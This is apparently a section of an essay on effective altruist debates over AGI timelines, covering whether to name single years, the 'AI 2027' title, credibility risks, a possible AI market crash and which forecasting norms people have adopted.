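Some effective altruists want people to talk about timelines less, and others mainly want them to stop naming single years. A few forecasters now publish their full uncertainty and explain their revisions, but still put years in the titles of their forecasts. There is no sign that the movement as a whole talks about dates less.

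### Talking less about dates

Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, made the case for discussing timelines less in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He thought timeline research had already served one of its main purposes, showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility. Surveys of AI researchers, official reports and a book by a co-author of the leading AI textbook all supported that conclusion. A slightly better survey was unlikely to persuade anyone still unconvinced.

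He also doubted that more accurate timelines would change what people did. Between 2020 and 2022 he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images. They were right, but this didn't help them prepare very much, because they still had to examine each system once it existed and coordinate with other organisations at the time. Most of the useful work, such as risk assessment, regulation and basic safety research, needed doing quickly whenever AGI might arrive. He accepted that plans for AGI in one year and in a hundred years would differ, but thought that differences within a reasonable range mostly didn't matter.

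That exception covers much more now than in 2022, since Ord's 80% interval alone runs from 3 to 100 years. Brundage said he would reconsider if he saw people sensibly change their plans because of timeline work, in ways that "AGI this century" couldn't justify. 80,000 Hours later cited the plausibility of AGI by 2030 when it narrowed its focus, and Coefficient Giving put shorter timelines first among its reasons for spending more on AI. These seem to be such cases, although both organisations could also see AI improving and might have changed course without formal forecasts.

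Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of PauseAI, argued more bluntly in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close. She wrote that they should therefore choose work that makes sense across many possible arrival dates for AI, such as campaigning for a pause. She had seen people drop projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which was usually worse. In her view, they forgot that a project can do good before it peaks and that AI may well arrive later than the median forecast.

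The calculation from the previous section shows when a new forecast should change a plan. Suppose a slow project would do 1.6 times as much good as a quick one, but would achieve nothing if AI arrived within five years. If leverage is equal, the slow project is better as long as the chance of AI arriving that soon is below 37.5%, because 1.6 × (1 − 0.375) = 1. Raising the estimate from 30% to 45% therefore reverses the choice, but raising it from 10% to 20% does not. Neel Nanda made a similar point in the comments. He agreed that people talk about timelines far too much, but thought it mattered whether AI was 2, 5, 20 or many more years away.

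The Forum user tlevin gave the fullest reply to Elmore, listing decisions that depend on timelines. If the current US administration will make the most important choices about AI, campaigners, including PauseAI, need a political strategy that suits it. If those choices are further off, officials may not remember what anyone said in 2025, so research could be worth more than public statements. Donors have less reason to save if the choices are close. Another user said that people who want influence within one American party should lean towards the Republicans if they expect AI before January 2029, but that the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency after that.

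tlevin also argued that most people, including many who will make the key decisions, didn't yet believe that very powerful AI could arrive within the decade. Forecasts with evidence behind them had already won attention in governments and helped the movement choose its own strategy. Elmore answered that dates create panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the danger. tlevin thought that a specific forecast could also calm people, since the models sometimes gave later dates than the talk at AI companies and Bay Area parties. It might also rouse those who felt vaguely that nothing could be done. Neither of them had data on how audiences react.

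In the same thread, the blogger titotal warned of a different danger, that investors who hear AGI is close will rush to fund it. Ben West had worried about this before publishing research he thought Elmore might have in mind. Afterwards he found that almost everyone who took short timelines seriously also took the risk seriously. The venture capitalists he heard from mostly wanted to back small companies that build on existing models. He admitted the people who contacted him weren't a random sample.

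*AI 2027* offers some evidence for both sides. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said the scenario attracted more attention than he expected, about the 90th percentile of his forecast, and was bringing people into AI safety. But readers also focused on the date more than the team expected, partly, he thought, because of the name.

### Why *AI 2027* kept its date

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, according to the history that Lifland and colleagues compiled. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and by then Lifland's median was about 2031. In 2026, a reader commenting on Ord's EA Forum essay asked why the scenario hadn't been set in 2029 or 2030, and said that choosing the most likely year seemed slightly disingenuous.

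One co-author explained that moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work, and that the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a compromise between the authors. The co-author thought a forecaster's most likely year was a fair choice if it fell roughly between their 15% and 85% points and they were open about it. The co-author said catchiness had not been an explicit consideration, but conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a somewhat later date.

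The reader still thought this was poor communication, because even 2030 sounds like science fiction to most people, and if 2027 passes quietly, many will decide that "those tech-bro idiots" are always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. Another user replied that public figures also have a duty to warn people about a serious danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. They also compared the scenario to a work plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months but list steps that add up to only four, because nobody can say in advance which delays will occur.

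The duty to warn is a good reason to publish an early scenario, but a weaker reason to put the year in the title, because the title leaves out the probability that the warning is about. Anyone who read further could find that probability. On the day of publication, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* told readers to think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the writers saw roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast.

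Kokotajlo also worried about the title, but thought renaming the scenario would have significant drawbacks and only repeat what the team had said all along. He planned to add an "AI 2032" scenario based on Lifland's median. Instead, the AI Futures Project's next big scenario, published in July 2026, was *AI 2040*. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The group announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. Anyone who sees only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could still conclude that the group had moved its forecast 13 years later.

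Journalists have made subtler mistakes with the group's dates. Lifland and colleagues complained that several newspapers compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new median, 2030. This made the delay look like three years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by only about two, from 2028 to 2030. The newspapers also credited Kokotajlo with dates on the group's website that came from Lifland's estimates. The group had labelled the dates as Lifland's, but it then changed the website to show Kokotajlo's by default.

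### Losing credibility

In 2023, a writer on the EA Forum worried that efforts to publicise the risk from AI had been "too successful too soon". The writer thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30, but the media coverage sounded much more urgent. Politicians who had taken the warnings seriously might therefore look silly by 2028, just as the real danger was approaching and their support mattered most.

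As a remedy, the author suggested telling the public that such AI could well be over a decade away, and explaining why the work had to start anyway. The author also advised against antagonising people who study the harms of existing AI, because in five years those people might appear to have been right.

One commenter replied that AI would be doing very impressive things by 2033 even if transformative AI was decades away, so few people would think of 2023 as a false alarm. The author called this a strong counter-argument. Another commenter expected people to enjoy useful and apparently harmless products and accuse the "doomers" of having cried wolf. The first commenter has been closer to the truth so far, though the year the author worried about is still more than a year away. Most Americans now think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and AI has become a major political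 issue.

Ord has a similar fear about named years. He writes that most people treat such a year as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they will understand it as a median. He expects some of this in 2027 because so many people have heard of the scenario. On the AI Futures Project's November figures, the chance that expert-level AI will not have arrived by the end of that year is 35% to 65%, so the forecasters could look foolish even if their forecasts were reasonable.

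The reader who objected to the title also asked what to tell friends who don't think in probabilities. The answer "between 2030 and 2040" had sounded uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Someone else proposed giving the 25%, 50% and 75% points, as American universities do for admitted students' test scores, but the reader thought three numbers would confuse nine in ten people.

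Ord's version is easy to say aloud, but it depends on who counts as a leading forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, so someone relying on that panel couldn't say "probably before 2040". Naming the forecasters, as Clarke recommended for anyone who defers to others, would be more honest.

### If an AI bubble bursts

On 5 December 2025, Bouchard published her essay on the AI bubble as a time capsule to be opened when the bubble burst. She hoped for a rethink like the one after FTX collapsed. But she feared that effective altruists would avoid the lesson by reinterpreting their predictions until they seemed correct, as she thinks the futurist Ray Kurzweil does, or by repeatedly postponing the date, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving Teslas.

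Richard Chappell, a philosopher, replied that the decision depended on whether imminent AGI was likely enough to justify precautions, not on whether AGI was in fact imminent. A burst bubble wouldn't show that the precautions were unreasonable, just as an election forecaster hasn't failed when a candidate given a 40% chance wins. Bouchard objected to this kind of argument because election forecasters publish their polls and methods, so outsiders can check how far the polls missed. Forecasts of AGI offer few such tests, and excusing a burst bubble removes one of them. This criticism is fair to make of people who give a date from intuition alone, but it applies less to the AI Futures Project, which publishes its model and grades its scenario's earlier predictions.

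A user called Jason made the more practical point that policies to make AI safer need support from outside the movement. If outsiders come to associate AI safety with imminent AGI, an AI market crash could badly damage the field's credibility, even if the work was still justified. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a LessWrong post, more optimistically predicts that a crash would leave AI companies short of money and less able to fight restrictions, while journalists and the public turn against them. Both could happen in the same crash, leaving the movement with weaker opponents but also less influence.

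A fall in the market and a late AGI are different events. Share prices depend on what AI can do, but also on interest rates, competition and how much investors have already paid. AI could approach human ability while cheap rivals left its makers with little profit, or it could make large profits by making office workers much more productive without coming close to AGI. Remmelt and Marcus therefore defined a crash in their bet by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Remmelt thought investment could collapse while subscription revenue mostly held up.

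Technology share prices and AI timeline forecasts diverged in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October and had fallen by 47.5% by 20 November, as Bomey reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell by 17.9%. During this decline, on 10 November, the AI Futures Project made its largest move towards earlier dates.

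The causes of the fall in tech stocks have different implications for timelines. One was a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, which has almost no bearing on when AGI will come. Nvidia reported runaway demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. Other causes could delay AI without being evidence that anyone had overrated it. Credit became tighter, and voters in the November elections backed pauses on building data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites a UBS estimate that such pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028. If that capacity isn't built on schedule, anyone who thinks progress depends on computing power should move their timeline somewhat later.

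The best evidence for Bouchard came on 4 December, when Nvidia's share price fell nearly 8% in a day. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) attributes the fall partly to a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets. Weak demand would be a reason to doubt that AI is as useful as its developers believe. But a company can miss an ambitious target while growing quickly, and revenues were still far above the levels in Remmelt and Marcus's bet.

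At least one person who replied to the essay changed their view of AGI, but in the opposite direction to the one Bouchard hoped for. In December 2025 this commenter favoured moving some resources from AI to other causes. By February 2026 they saw AGI as a real near-term risk, because AI had learned to solve unfamiliar problems without the new kind of system they had thought it would need. They later added that AGI within ten years was still quite unlikely, but that existing AI was dangerous enough to justify the work.

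### Which norms have people adopted?

The AI Futures Project has made the clearest changes. In its April 2026 update, it tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, and it published updates in August and November. In August it also clarified that its dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, after finding that its forecasters had been answering slightly different questions.

A few people have said whom they defer to. Kokotajlo said in the August update that he had assumed slower growth in coding uplift partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher. Ord's leading critic on the Forum gives probabilities close to their own independent impression, to avoid starting a cascade, and adds that taking other people's views into account would make their median somewhat later. Public bets are an older practice, but few people make them.

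The proposal to talk less about dates has had less visible success, and one group publishes new forecasts every few months. In the thread under Elmore's post, Todd defended writing about timelines for readers who hadn't yet heard the arguments, but he agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month. He said he would try to have 80,000 Hours' new career guide explain that spending several years building skills or an organisation can multiply a person's influence about tenfold, which can easily outweigh the risk of being too late.
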